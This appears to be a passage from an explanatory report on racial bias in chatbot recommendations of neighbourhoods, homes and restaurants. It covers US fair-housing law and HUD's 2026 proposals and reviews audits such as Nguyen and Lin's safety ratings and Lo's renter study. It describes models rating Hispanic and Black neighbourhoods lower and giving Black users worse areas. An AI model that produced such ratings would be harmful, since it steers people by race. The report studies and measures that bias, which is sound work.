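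A chatbot that follows a user's request for neighbours of their own race isn't secretly narrowing their options, but it is choosing homes by a criterion that human agents avoid for fear of breaking the law. The Florida broker who got ChatGPT to link to homes in Black and Jewish neighbourhoods told Inman that the results troubled him, even though he had asked for them.

Rating a café for research is much further from what the Act forbids, because a café isn't a dwelling and a score in a researcher's spreadsheet doesn't direct anyone to a home. Separate civil-rights laws prohibit restaurants from turning customers away because of race, but they don't generally stop a researcher from estimating who the customers are. The legal position could change if a listing site showed renters how strongly the cafés near each flat appeal to white people, because the same ratings could then become a statement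 of racial preference about housing.

### The law as of December 2026

Federal policy is moving against disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its regulations on them and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). The proposal followed President Trump's April 2025 order that agencies stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. HUD also argues that its rules add little clarity, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law.

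In August, HUD (2026) made a second proposal, which would end disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive its funding. The January plan was still a proposal then, and the new public comment period ran into October.

Neither proposal changes the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and only the Court or Congress can undo that. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that state laws allowing such claims would also be unaffected. But Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that claims could become more complex and harder to bring.

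HUD is making claims based on unequal results harder. This change would probably matter least when users state their race, because giving a Black user a different list can be challenged as disparate treatment. It would matter more when users only hint at their race. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models usually denied having considered race in such cases, so a user would struggle to prove disparate treatment. A claim based on unequal results would avoid that difficulty.

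HUD has also taken a narrower view of steering. In his April 2026 letter assuring agents that they may discuss crime and schools, Trainor wrote that unlawful steering requires intentional discrimination, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD says sharing crime, school data doesn't violate Fair Housing Act*. He relied partly on a federal appeals court ruling, quoted in BAM's *HUD Says NAR's 'Misguided Advice' on Crime and School Data*, that a broker who steers customers of every race to the same neighbourhood isn't guilty of racial steering.

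The National Association of Realtors' *FAQs on steering crime and schools* says that buyers should have accurate information on both subjects, but that agents still can't direct clients towards or away from a neighbourhood because of race. So the two sides disagree more about how cautious an agent needs to be than about the rule itself.

Under HUD's interpretation, ChatGPT's first answers to Delmelle probably weren't steering, because she hadn't mentioned race and a white user might have received the same warnings about Kensington and Kingsessing. ChatGPT's answer changed when she mentioned a Black family, which comes much closer to steering. A stereotyped description could therefore be lawful if every user receives it. Even an accurate description could be part of unlawful steering if ChatGPT gives it only to Black users.

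States may be stricter. Fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in September 2026 guidance that civil-rights protections in housing remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). A chatbot company operating nationwide would have to consider those states' laws even if HUD brought no cases.

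No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's neighbourhood recommendations can amount to steering. The closest federal precedent is a 2022 case in which the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over software that decided who saw housing advertisements. The two sides settled that year. A court in Washington, DC, has since allowed a separate suit over algorithmic bias at Meta to proceed. Both cases concern how advertisements are delivered, and the people left out never see the offer. A chatbot's user can ask for more neighbourhoods, but would first have to suspect that some are missing.

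## Can accurate knowledge of a place be separated from stereotype?

Under fair-housing law, an accurate answer can still be discriminatory. Planners who want to use appeal estimates as data have a different problem, because they need the estimates to reflect the places themselves, not just what people believe about the groups who live or eat there.

Defenders of the models say their ratings reflect real differences. Neighbourhoods do differ in crime, prices and bus routes, and a model that described them all alike would be useless. Critics say the models also mark neighbourhoods down for their residents' race. Both can be right about the same rating, since a model might take two points off a neighbourhood's safety score for its robberies and another point because of its residents' race.

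A correlation between a model's ratings and race doesn't show whether the model is relying on accurate knowledge or on a stereotype. Suppose one model rates neighbourhoods purely by recorded crime, and another purely by the share of Black residents. In a city where the neighbourhoods with the most crime also have the most Black residents, the two models will give nearly the same ratings. Their ratings will differ only for the exceptions, which are mostly Black neighbourhoods with little crime and mostly white ones with a lot, and segregated cities have few of either. Income makes the two explanations even harder to separate, because poorer neighbourhoods tend to have more crime and, in many American cities, more Black or Hispanic residents.

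To separate accurate knowledge from stereotype, researchers can measure the facts about a place and control for them statistically, or they can show people the same place and change only the race of its residents. Social scientists used both methods to study people long before anyone used them to study chatbots.

### What people get wrong about neighbourhoods

Quillian and Pager (2001), in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, matched census data and police figures to surveys in which about 7,900 residents of Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore described crime in their own neighbourhoods. Many crimes never reach the police, so for Chicago and Seattle they added a second measure of crime, based on how many survey respondents in each area had been victims.

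In Chicago, residents perceived more crime where young Black men made up more of the population. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with an increase of 0.30 standard deviations in perceived crime, or 0.23 after controlling for both measures of crime and for the area's poverty and affluence. The police crime rate had a much weaker association with perceived crime, at 0.09. Racial make-up also predicted perceived crime in the other two cities, though in Seattle the crime rate mattered more.

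The method depends on how well the controls measure crime. The Chicago victim figures came from an average of about 26 respondents per area, few enough for chance to distort them. If a control measures crime badly, the regression can attribute some of the effect of real crime to race. Quillian and Pager accept that a mismeasured factor could explain part of their result, although they find stereotypes more plausible. They also point out that white people who most strongly associate Black neighbours with crime tend to move away from them, so a survey of those who stayed probably understates the effect.

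In *Seeing Disorder*, Sampson and Raudenbush (2004) used a better control for the related question of how much litter, graffiti, public drinking and similar disorder people perceive. They sent a vehicle with video cameras slowly down every street in nearly 500 small areas of Chicago, and trained observers recorded what was there, instead of relying on police records. They compared the recordings with interviews of about 3,500 residents.

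*Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (2005), a summary by Sampson and Raudenbush of their research, reports that residents perceived more disorder where cameras had recorded more. But once Sampson and Raudenbush accounted for the area's poverty and racial make-up, the link between perceived disorder and observed physical disorder disappeared, and the link with observed social disorder halved. Residents of every group, including Black residents, perceived more disorder as the Black share of the population rose.

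Residents might have known about problems that a passing camera missed. To check this, Sampson and Raudenbush used a survey of 725 community leaders who worked in these areas but lived elsewhere. The leaders perceived more disorder in areas with more Black residents, even after the analysis controlled for the recordings and the residents' opinions.

An experiment avoids the problem of imperfect controls. *In the eye of the beholder* showed everyone the same neighbourhoods but randomly varied whether the residents were white, Black or a mixture. White participants who saw white residents rated the neighbourhoods more highly than those who saw Black residents on four of five measures, which included safety, upkeep and school quality. Only the residents' race differed, so it must account for the result.

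Language models learn partly from opinions like these, so a model could report a neighbourhood's reputation accurately and still be wrong about the neighbourhood. It also matters whose opinion the model reports. ICPSR's *Detecting biases in GenAI models' perceptions of urban neighborhoods* describes a study in which Bollen, Higton and Sands had several models rate street-view images of Detroit for wealth, safety and disorder, and showed the same images to 800 people across the country and more than 2,400 local people. The title of their paper, "Nationally representative, locally misaligned", suggests that the models' ratings matched national opinion better than local opinion.

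### A neighbourhood's name and its coordinates

Nguyen and Lin compared models' safety ratings with crime records to find out whether the models do more than repeat a place's reputation. Seven models rated how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. Six date from 2024, and the seventh, DeepSeek V4, is from 2026.

Each model rated each neighbourhood three times, given only its name, only its latitude and longitude, or both. The coordinates identify the same place without the name or any reputation attached to it. A model that based its risk ratings on the location should give similar ratings each time.

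With coordinates alone, six of the seven models gave almost the same rating to every part of Chicago, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points or less on the 10-point scale. With names, the standard deviation ranged from 0.20 to 1.67 points. GPT-4o was the exception, with a standard deviation of 0.67 points with coordinates alone and 1.49 with names. This suggests that any accurate information about a neighbourhood's crime, and any stereotype about it, affects the ratings mostly through the name. Depending on names isn't a fault in itself, because people also know neighbourhoods by name.

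Nguyen and Lin didn't simply take the number each model printed. They used the probability that the model gave to every number from 1 to 10 and calculated the average. If a model gives 4 a probability of 60%, 5 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%, its rating is 4.5. This picks up differences that whole numbers would hide. They then analysed the ratings in four ways:

- Calibration is the rank correlation between a neighbourhood's safety rating and its violent crimes per 1,000 residents. A negative figure is good here, because it means the model gives lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more crime.
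- The name shift is the rating with the name minus the rating with coordinates alone. If it falls as the Black or Hispanic share of residents rises, the names of those neighbourhoods lower the rating more.
- The regression estimates how the rating changes with the group's share of residents when crime and income stay the same.
- The crime-matched pairs compare neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but very different shares of Black or Hispanic residents.

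The regression has this form:

Rating = a + b₁ × crime + b₂ × group share + b₃ × income

The regression uses crime, group share and the logarithm of income, each measured in standard deviations from the city's average. The important number is b₂, the coefficient on group share. If it is −0.5, a neighbourhood whose Hispanic share is one standard deviation higher gets a rating half a point lower than one with the same crime and income.

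Calibration and the name shift can't separate fact from stereotype. In all seven models, the name shift in Chicago fell as the Black share rose, but a model that used only information about crime would produce the same pattern. The regression and the matched pairs test for the difference.

### Chicago and Los Angeles

The table gives the main results, with regression figures and pair gaps in rating points. A negative figure means lower ratings for neighbourhoods with more Black residents in Chicago or more Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

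| Model | Calibration, Chicago | b₂, Chicago | Calibration, Los Angeles | b₂, Los Angeles | Pair gap, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | +0.06 | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | +0.03 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.38 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.51 | +0.27 | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.65 | +0.14 | −0.57 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
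| GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.33 | −0.73 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.78 | +0.13 | −0.70 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

The calibration figures support the defenders. Every model gave lower ratings to Chicago neighbourhoods with more violent crime, and the ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 tracked crime quite closely. The same was true in Los Angeles except for Qwen2.5 7B, whose ratings had no clear relationship with crime there.

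In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the violent-crime rate have a correlation of 0.75. Nguyen and Lin conclude that they can't tell from Chicago whether the models respond to racial makeup or to crime. Comparing pairs of neighbourhoods matched on crime rate didn't help, because only eight pairs had similar enough rates. In those pairs, four models gave the neighbourhoods with more Black residents lower ratings on average and three gave them slightly higher ones, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

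Chicago is more informative than this suggests, because a regression can rule out large effects even when two correlated factors make it less precise. For all six models other than GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for the Chicago figure excludes the Los Angeles figure. If these models had penalised Black neighbourhoods in Chicago as heavily as Hispanic ones in Los Angeles, the regression would probably have shown it. The regression's control for crime assumes that ratings fall steadily as crime rises. If ratings instead level off among the most dangerous neighbourhoods, which in Chicago are mostly Black, the regression would underestimate any penalty for race. Even so, the evidence that models rate Black neighbourhoods lower than their crime warrants is much weaker than the evidence about Hispanic neighbourhoods.

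Los Angeles allows a clearer comparison because its Hispanic neighbourhoods vary more in crime levels. Nguyen and Lin found 28 pairs of neighbourhoods there, with one in each pair at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods lower on average, by 0.18 to 2.30 points. With coordinates alone, the gap disappeared for every model except GPT-4o, for which it shrank to 0.34 points.

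The regression also predicts that GPT-4o-mini will rate a neighbourhood that is 78% Hispanic 1.14 points lower than one that is 11% Hispanic with equal crime and income. The difference in crime between the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods, by itself, lowers the model's rating by about the same amount.

The wording of the question doesn't explain the pattern. Nguyen and Lin tried ten versions, including one about renting a home and one about a child walking alone, and the direction of the results never changed for any model that gave usable answers. A neighbourhood's fame doesn't explain the pattern either. The penalty didn't shrink in any model when they controlled for how often people looked up the neighbourhood on Wikipedia and how often its name appeared in a large collection of training text.

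### Moving Englewood to Los Angeles

Nguyen and Lin also asked GPT-4o-mini about each neighbourhood as if it were in the other city. Chicago's Englewood, for example, became "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles". The ratings barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the original and misplaced names. The ratings still followed crime in the neighbourhood's real city. For the Los Angeles names, they still fell as the real neighbourhood's Hispanic share rose, after controlling for crime.

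Nguyen and Lin take this as proof that the rating depends on the name, not the place, and that they therefore aren't merely measuring real differences. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second isn't, because a name can trigger accurate knowledge as well as a stereotype. A well-informed person asked about Englewood in Los Angeles might assume that the questioner had mixed up the cities, and answer about the Englewood in Chicago. GPT-4o-mini may have done the same. A name invented to sound Hispanic would be a better test, because no real neighbourhood could justify the rating.

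### Income and the kind of crime

The matched pairs have similar crime rates but different incomes, so some of the gap between them may reflect wealth instead of ethnicity. This probably matters most for DeepSeek V4, which had the largest gap, at 2.30 points. Its regression, which controls for income, predicts a difference of only 1.35 points between neighbourhoods that are 11% and 78% Hispanic, and less than 1.8 points between the least and most Hispanic neighbourhoods in the city, at 4% and 92%. The regression figures are therefore safer to use than the 2.30-point gap, which shouldn't be read as a penalty for being Hispanic.

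The crime measure also fits the question only loosely. The models rated the risk of walking alone at night, but the violent crimes in the data include daytime attacks and assaults by partners at home. The rate is also per resident, which exaggerates the danger in a district with many visitors and few homes. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime by this measure but one has more street robberies at night, a model that rates that one less safe may be right. The regression also omits street lighting and traffic, which could affect the risk. Nguyen and Lin could reduce the mismatch by counting only street crimes committed after dark, if the police records allow it.

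### Whether police records can be trusted

Critics argue that crime statistics partly measure where police go. Zhuo (2024), in *Essays in the Economics of Crime and Policing*, reports joint research that tracked officers' phones in the 21 largest US cities. Officers spent more time in non-white neighbourhoods even after the researchers controlled for crime rates, population density and socioeconomic factors. If police record more offences in Hispanic neighbourhoods because they are there more often, the records exaggerate the danger and make a low safety rating look more justified than it is. The real penalty would then be larger than Nguyen and Lin's estimate.

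Under-reporting has the opposite effect. Quillian and Pager note that people may not report crimes if they don't speak English or are afraid of the police. This could be common in immigrant neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. If so, the records understate crime there, and part of the apparent penalty accurately reflects unreported crime.

Nguyen and Lin compared homicide, which nearly always gets reported, with offences such as trespassing, whose recorded numbers depend heavily on where officers are sent. In Los Angeles the two rates are almost unrelated, which makes their effects easier to separate. All seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more homicides when the rate of lesser offences was held constant. At a given homicide rate, more of the lesser offences didn't lower the ratings.

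The models therefore seem to respond to serious violence and not to heavy policing, which is another point in their favour. But this doesn't show whether Hispanic neighbourhoods still get lower ratings at the same homicide rate. To find out, researchers could repeat the Los Angeles regression with homicide in place of all violent crime. Nguyen and Lin mapped GPT-4o-mini's ratings against homicide rates in Chicago, and found that it rated parts of the mostly Black South and West Sides less safe than their homicide rates predicted. But the map is weak evidence of a racial penalty, because the effect of the name on this model's ratings was almost unrelated to the Black share of the population once they controlled for violent crime.

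The Los Angeles results make a racial or ethnic penalty likely, since all seven models show it and the regression controls for crime and income. Its exact size is much less certain. Researchers can estimate an average penalty across 109 neighbourhoods, but someone who gets a score of 4 for a single neighbourhood can't tell how much of it comes from crime and how much from stereotype.

### Does a model that knows more stereotype more?

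Nguyen and Lin argue that better knowledge of a city leaves more room for stereotypes. They tested whether each model could identify which part of the city a neighbourhood was in, and whether it could distinguish real neighbourhoods from invented ones such as "Ferncroft Heights". In Los Angeles, models that did better on the location test had a stronger link between the name shift and the Hispanic share, with a rank correlation of −0.94. In Chicago the correlation was −0.47, which could easily be due to chance. The correlations for recognising real names were −0.71 and −0.75, and neither was statistically significant.

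Seven models from only four families are very few for a claim like this. The paper's discussion of its limitations is also more cautious than its results, and states that recognition doesn't predict the bias linearly.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem. The name shift doesn't control for crime, so a model that learns more about real crime will tend to show a larger shift, and therefore look more prejudiced, wherever crime and Hispanic share are positively correlated. Ranking the models by b₂, which controls for crime and income, weakens the correlation with name recognition in Los Angeles from −0.75 to −0.64. Some of the remaining correlation may arise because the weakest models rate every neighbourhood about the same, which leaves little room for a penalty.

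GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 had the best calibration in both cities, but both still penalised Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles. More knowledge seems to have made the ratings more accurate without removing the penalty.

### Tests in which only race changes

None of these neighbourhoods differs from another only in race. A test can come closer to isolating race by giving the model a written description of a neighbourhood and changing the residents' race. *LinguisticRedline* (2026), an audit by Simhadri, had Llama 3.1 8B rate crime risk from 1 to 10 for 2,000 descriptions of census tracts in ten large US cities. The descriptions combined population figures with local amenities. Among high-income areas, the model rated Black neighbourhoods four points riskier on average than identically described white ones.

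That gap is nearly twice as large as any that Nguyen and Lin's regression implies, even between the least and most Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles. It also involves richer Black neighbourhoods, which segregated cities have too few of for a good comparison. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a prompt that lists a neighbourhood's racial make-up may encourage a model to use it. In low-income areas, nearly every neighbourhood scored close to 10 whatever its racial make-up. This doesn't show that race had no effect there, because the white neighbourhoods were already near the top of the scale, which left the Black ones little room to score higher.

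In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate texts that were identical except for the names in them. Eighteen rated the texts as more aggressive when the names were associated with Black people. A model used to read restaurant reviews may therefore rate a complaint about slow service as more aggressive if the customer is called Jamal than if he is called Greg.

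Companies train their models to avoid openly racist answers, so a model may do well when a question is obviously about prejudice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did very well on three standard tests of bias. Some questions on one test didn't give enough information to answer, and GPT-4 correctly pointed this out for 98% of them. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models from 2023 and 2024 two less direct tests.

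In the word-association test, the model chooses "black" or "white" for each word on a list. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words, such as "wonderful", to white and all eight unpleasant ones, such as "painful", to black. In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then decides between them. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job.

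The word test probably overstates the racial part of the bias, because English uses "black" and "white" for bad and good in phrases that have nothing to do with people. The bias was smaller when the models matched words to African and Arabic names, and it disappeared for Asian and Hispanic names. Both tests also force a choice, which can exaggerate a slight tendency, as in Wu and Wang's venue predictions. The decision test is more relevant to places because it involves people and consequences, and in that test the bias extended to Hispanic and Asian names.

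Bai and colleagues' results are still a good reason not to treat passing a direct test as evidence that a model's appeal ratings are fair. A model might reject the statement that Black customers dislike art galleries but rate every gallery 3 out of 10 for Black visitors.

### What a sound test of appeal ratings would need

None of these studies tests an appeal rating for a restaurant or a shop. Such a test needs a record of who actually visits. Estimating visitors' race from their home areas, as Fan and colleagues did, would risk comparing one guess with another. The building-level records that Couture and colleagues used for chain restaurants are more precise, and a survey at the door would be better still, though more expensive.

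The model also has to predict something that researchers can check. They could ask it what percentage of nearby Hispanic residents visit the diner in a month, since a rating of 8 out of 10 for Hispanic customers doesn't correspond to any number of visits. *Race and Biases in Perceptions of the Risk of Criminal Victimization* (Quillian and Pager, 2007) similarly compared people's estimates of their risk of becoming a crime victim with their actual experiences. Researchers can keep the 0-to-10 ratings by converting them into predicted visits, but they should use the same conversion for every group, because fitting a separate one for Black customers would correct the error researchers are testing for.

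The researchers should then report the error for each group:

Average error for a group = (1/n) × Σ (predicted visit rate − actual visit rate)

Here n is the number of venues. A single error for the whole population can hide a large error for one group. Suppose a city is 80% white and 20% Black, and the model is typically wrong by 2 percentage points for white residents and 15 for Black residents. The overall error is 4.6 points (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15), which looks fairly good. The formula keeps plus and minus signs because they show whether the model predicts too many visits or too few. Researchers also need the typical size of the error, ignoring sign, because a model that is 15 points too high for half the venues and 15 points too low for the rest has an average error of zero.

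Finally, the comparison has to separate the effect of race from the effects of price and distance. If the art gallery on Tamsin Street charges $25 and most Black residents live an hour away, few of them will visit, whatever they think of the art. Researchers could compare venues that charge about the same, and Black and white residents who live about equally far from them. Branches of one chain would be especially useful, as they were for Couture and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' restaurant audit similarly compared the recommendations that different users received from identical pools of venues.

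Suppose that, after this matching, 12% of white residents and 9% of Black residents visit the gallery in a month. A model that predicts those rates is accurate about a real difference, even if nobody knows the reason for it. If it instead predicts 14% and 2%, the direction is right but the predicted gap is four times the real one. A single gallery is weak evidence, so the test would need many venues in more than one city.

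Close matches may be scarce. Nguyen and Lin found only eight usable pairs among Chicago's 77 areas, and the same segregation could leave few galleries or diners that are equally near to Black and white residents. Researchers should check how many matches a city offers before they collect any ratings. If they loosen the matching criteria to get more, they may mistake the effects of distance for differences in taste.

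## Does race still matter when a newer model picks from a fixed list?

Researchers who give every user the same list of places don't have to find matched places. A fixed list also resembles some real housing tools, in which a model chooses among homes that a search has already found.

In September 2026, Lo tested whether hints of a renter's race affect such choices, using three models from that year: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-sol, and Anthropic's claude-opus-5.

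### Four versions of the same renter

Lo wrote requests for 150 imaginary renters in New York City. Each renter gave a maximum rent, a number of bedrooms, a workplace and a maximum commute, and named rent, commute or neighbourhood as the top priority. The model picked five homes from 120 real listings, which showed only the address, borough, ZIP code, rent, bedrooms and commuting time. Forty of the homes met all the renter's requirements, and each of the other 80 failed exactly one.

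Every request came in four versions. One had no name, one ended with a white-sounding first name, such as Emily or Greg, and one ended with a Black-sounding first name, such as Tamika or Jamal. The fourth mentioned a city voucher that covered part of the rent. New York City law bars discrimination by source of income, though a voucher isn't in itself a sign of race. The rest of the request, the listings and their order stayed the same.

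Lo compared each of the other versions with the unnamed one on rent, commute, broken requirements, and how often the model picked a home when another on the list was clearly better. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. In the other, claude-opus-5 picked homes that were $27.60 a month cheaper for voucher holders, which probably helps them.

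Lo didn't directly compare white-sounding names with Black-sounding names, but the difference can be calculated from the averages. With gpt-5.6-luna, average rents were $5.32 a month higher for white-sounding names than for no name, and $7.82 higher for Black-sounding names, so the two sets differed by only $2.50.

Another 105 comparisons covered census figures for the areas around the recommended homes, and none was significant. The table gives typical figures for gpt-5.6-luna.

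| Version of the request | Black residents | Hispanic residents | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 4.2% | 9.6% | $158,125 |
| White-sounding name | 4.7% | 9.6% | $158,125 |
| Black-sounding name | 4.7% | 9.6% | $159,605 |
| Voucher | 4.2% | 9.6% | $158,125 |

The models were much worse at saving renters money. Even when told that rent mattered most, gpt-5.6-luna picked homes that cost about $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones.

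### Replicate noise as a yardstick

Lo sent every request three times to measure replicate noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same request. Lo also decided in advance not to report an effect of identity as systematic bias if it was smaller than this noise.

Repeating the question changed gpt-5.6-luna's rents far more than changing the name did. The standard deviation was about $190 between repeats (variance 36,132) and about $13 between the four versions (variance 164).

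This comparison shows whether one renter would notice a difference, but it is a poor test of whether a bias exists, because noise averages out over many renters and a consistent bias doesn't. If a model's picks cost Black renters an average of $40 a month more, or $480 a year, no single renter could detect that among swings of $190. That bias would not count under Lo's rule. The voucher result for claude-opus-5 didn't count either, although a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

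The averages are better evidence, and they support Lo's conclusion more strongly than Lo suggests. Lo warns that the study could have missed a difference of $50 a month, and gives a range of roughly $350 either way. That range seems to describe individual renters, not the average. With 150 renters and three answers to each version, replicate noise gives the average difference between two versions a standard error of:

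√(2 × 190² ÷ (150 × 3)) ≈ $13

Lo's p-values for the names imply about the same figure. The margin of error is therefore about $25 either way, so an average difference of $50 would probably have shown up.

Missing answers add some uncertainty. About 3% of requests produced no usable answer, and with gpt-5.6-luna this happened twice as often for unnamed renters as for those with Black-sounding names. Lo calculated that if the missing answers were as extreme as possible, rents for renters with Black-sounding names could be from $120 lower to $140 higher than for unnamed renters, though such an extreme pattern is unlikely.

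### Whether the names worked as a sign of race

A bigger doubt is whether the models connected the names with race. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, another recent OpenAI model, to infer users' race from their requests. It identified 99.3% of users as Black when the request stated this, but only 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names, when the only clue was a Black-associated first name. If Lo's models are similar, race may have had little influence on their answers for most of the Black-sounding names.

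The names also differ in social class. Eleven of Lo's 18 white-sounding names are in the quarter of white names whose bearers have the best-educated mothers, while none of the 14 Black-sounding names is in the equivalent quarter of Black names. Lo argues that this strengthens the null result because bias by race and bias by class would push in the same direction, but that is true only if the models responded to the names at all.

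The listings also gave the models little opportunity to steer renters. They were mostly for expensive homes, and the areas the models recommended were typically about 38% non-white, compared with 76% for the city's typical census tract. A model can't send Black renters to mostly Black areas if few of the suitable homes are there. The listings also didn't name any neighbourhoods, and Nguyen and Lin found that most models' safety ratings barely varied without those names.

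### Stated race and a fixed list

In an earlier study, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) had 16 models choose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 for someone who said they were Black or white and were moving to one of ten large US cities. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Fifteen of the 16 models recommended areas with a clearly lower opportunity index to Black users. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, whose gap was close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was 2.5 points, as if the Black users' areas were a full standard deviation worse on two of the index's seven measures and half a standard deviation worse on a third.

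Larger models often did worse. The gap was 0.86 points for the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 3.21 for the one with 72 billion. Jung and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire on racism, and the models that gave less racist answers tended to have larger gaps. A company that relied on the questionnaire could easily have chosen a model with a larger gap.

These older models therefore treated Black and white users differently even with a fixed list. But the users mentioned only their race, their city and whether they wanted to rent or buy, so race was the only personal detail for choosing among 20 neighbourhoods. Lo's renters gave a budget and a commute, which ruled out most of the list. Race might also have affected the older models' choices less if the users had said more about what they needed.

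### Restaurants from a list of 100

Chen and colleagues compared open-ended and fixed-list requests for restaurant recommendations. The model either named ten restaurants from memory or chose ten from a list of 100 real ones. They sent nearly a million requests about 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, Chicago, Houston, New York and San Francisco. The 320 imaginary users differed in income, age, sex and whether they lived nearby or were visiting. Two of the five models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are from 2026.

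The list almost completely stopped the models from inventing restaurants. Without it, 31.1% of the names they gave matched no real restaurant nearby. But even with 3,200 picks from every list of 100, each model never picked 41.5% of the restaurants on average. All five models left out the same 18.8% of the restaurants, although only 2.0% would be expected if their omissions were unrelated.

The picks also depended on the user. People spent more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants recommended to the richest users as at those recommended to the poorest. Some of this difference is useful, since richer people can afford more expensive meals. But when every user stated the same budget, the richest still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per visit, and 8 of the 13 original differences between groups of users remained.

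The audit shows that a user's profile can affect choices from a fixed list, but it didn't vary race, so it doesn't show whether race affects them. Sex may be the closest comparison because, like race, it is a poor guide to what someone wants to spend on dinner. Before users stated a budget, the models picked slightly cheaper and less popular restaurants for women than for men. The main figures for users combine older and newer models, so they don't show whether the newer ones make smaller distinctions.

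### Why the results don't conflict

Lo's null result and the earlier findings of steering come from different tests. Liu et al. and Samad et al. had older models name areas from memory for people whose race the prompt stated. Lo had newer models choose from a list for people whose names only hinted at their race. Any of these differences, alone or together, could explain why Lo found no effect.

The evidence on newer models is the thinnest. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 recommended asking for a salary about $1,239 a year higher when it had inferred that the user was Black instead of white. This is weak evidence about steering, because the difference favours Black users and the advice was not about places, but it suggests that race can still affect newer models' answers.

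Lo warns against extending the null result to open-ended search, because the fixed list removed the model's choice of where to look. In practice, a chatbot might suggest three neighbourhoods to a Black family and then rank the homes for sale in them. The ranking could be fair even if the chatbot had already left half the city out of its suggestions.

Web search may not solve this. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna live search in the open-ended test, the pattern of restaurants it overlooked across neighbourhoods was much the same as without search (a correlation of 0.93). A model with web search still chooses what to look for.

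None of these audits tested a 2026 model on open-ended requests for places from users who stated their race. That test would be most relevant to someone who writes, "I'm Black and moving here with two kids."

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Lo proposes testing the same renters with a fixed list, a list the model retrieves itself, and no list. This would show how much the freedom to choose places matters. But if the renters still only signed their names, a null result in all three versions could just mean that names are a weak cue. A fuller experiment would also vary how the user's race comes up and how old the model is, in every combination.

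The main measure could be the percentage of Black residents in the places recommended to a Black user, minus the percentage for a white user with the same request. Suppose the gaps, in percentage points, came out like this:

| | Race stated | First name only |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, from memory | 20 | 4 |
| Older model, fixed list | 12 | 2.4 |
| Newer model, from memory | 10 | 2 |
| Newer model, fixed list | 6 | 1.2 |

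These numbers are invented, but they show how comparing the existing studies could mislead. The earlier audits correspond to the 20 at the top left and Lo's to the 1.2 at the bottom right. In this example, using a name instead of stating race made the biggest difference, but someone who saw only those two figures might credit the newer model or the fixed list with almost ending the problem. A user who stated their race would still face a gap of 6 points with a newer model and a fixed list.

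The older and newer models should come from the same company where possible, as with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna in the restaurant audit. Otherwise, differences between companies could look like progress over time. The fixed list should cover the full racial range of the city's neighbourhoods and include those the models name from memory, because a narrow list would shrink the gap by itself. Some requests should also be vague. A stereotype might have the most influence when renters say the neighbourhood matters most, as a third of Lo's did, but Lo's comparisons combine them with renters who cared most about rent or commuting.

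The experiment should also include users whose race the chatbot has stored from an earlier conversation, as Samad and colleagues recommend for future audits. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) distinguishes memories that a user has asked a chatbot to save from those it infers from past chats. According to OpenAI's description of saved memories, quoted in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked and considers them in all future responses unless the user deletes them. Someone who mentioned being Black while asking about hair products could therefore get different housing advice months later, without mentioning race again. Researchers could test this by saving the user's race in one chat and asking for neighbourhoods in another.

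A null result would be more convincing if the researchers decided beforehand what size of gap would be too small to matter, then showed that the whole margin of error fell below it. Lo used this method, called equivalence testing, to show that clearer instructions about rent changed the results by less than $50 a month, but did not use it to test the effect of names. By the estimate above, the difference between gpt-5.6-luna's rents for the two sets of names would probably pass the same $50 test.

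## Which remedies work, and where they stop

A developer who finds that race affects a model's answers about places can change the information in the prompt, the instructions, the software around the model, or the model itself. Each approach has reduced bias in at least one test, but the clearest successes came from tests on loans and prices, where the right answer is easier to define.

### Hiding the name or the race

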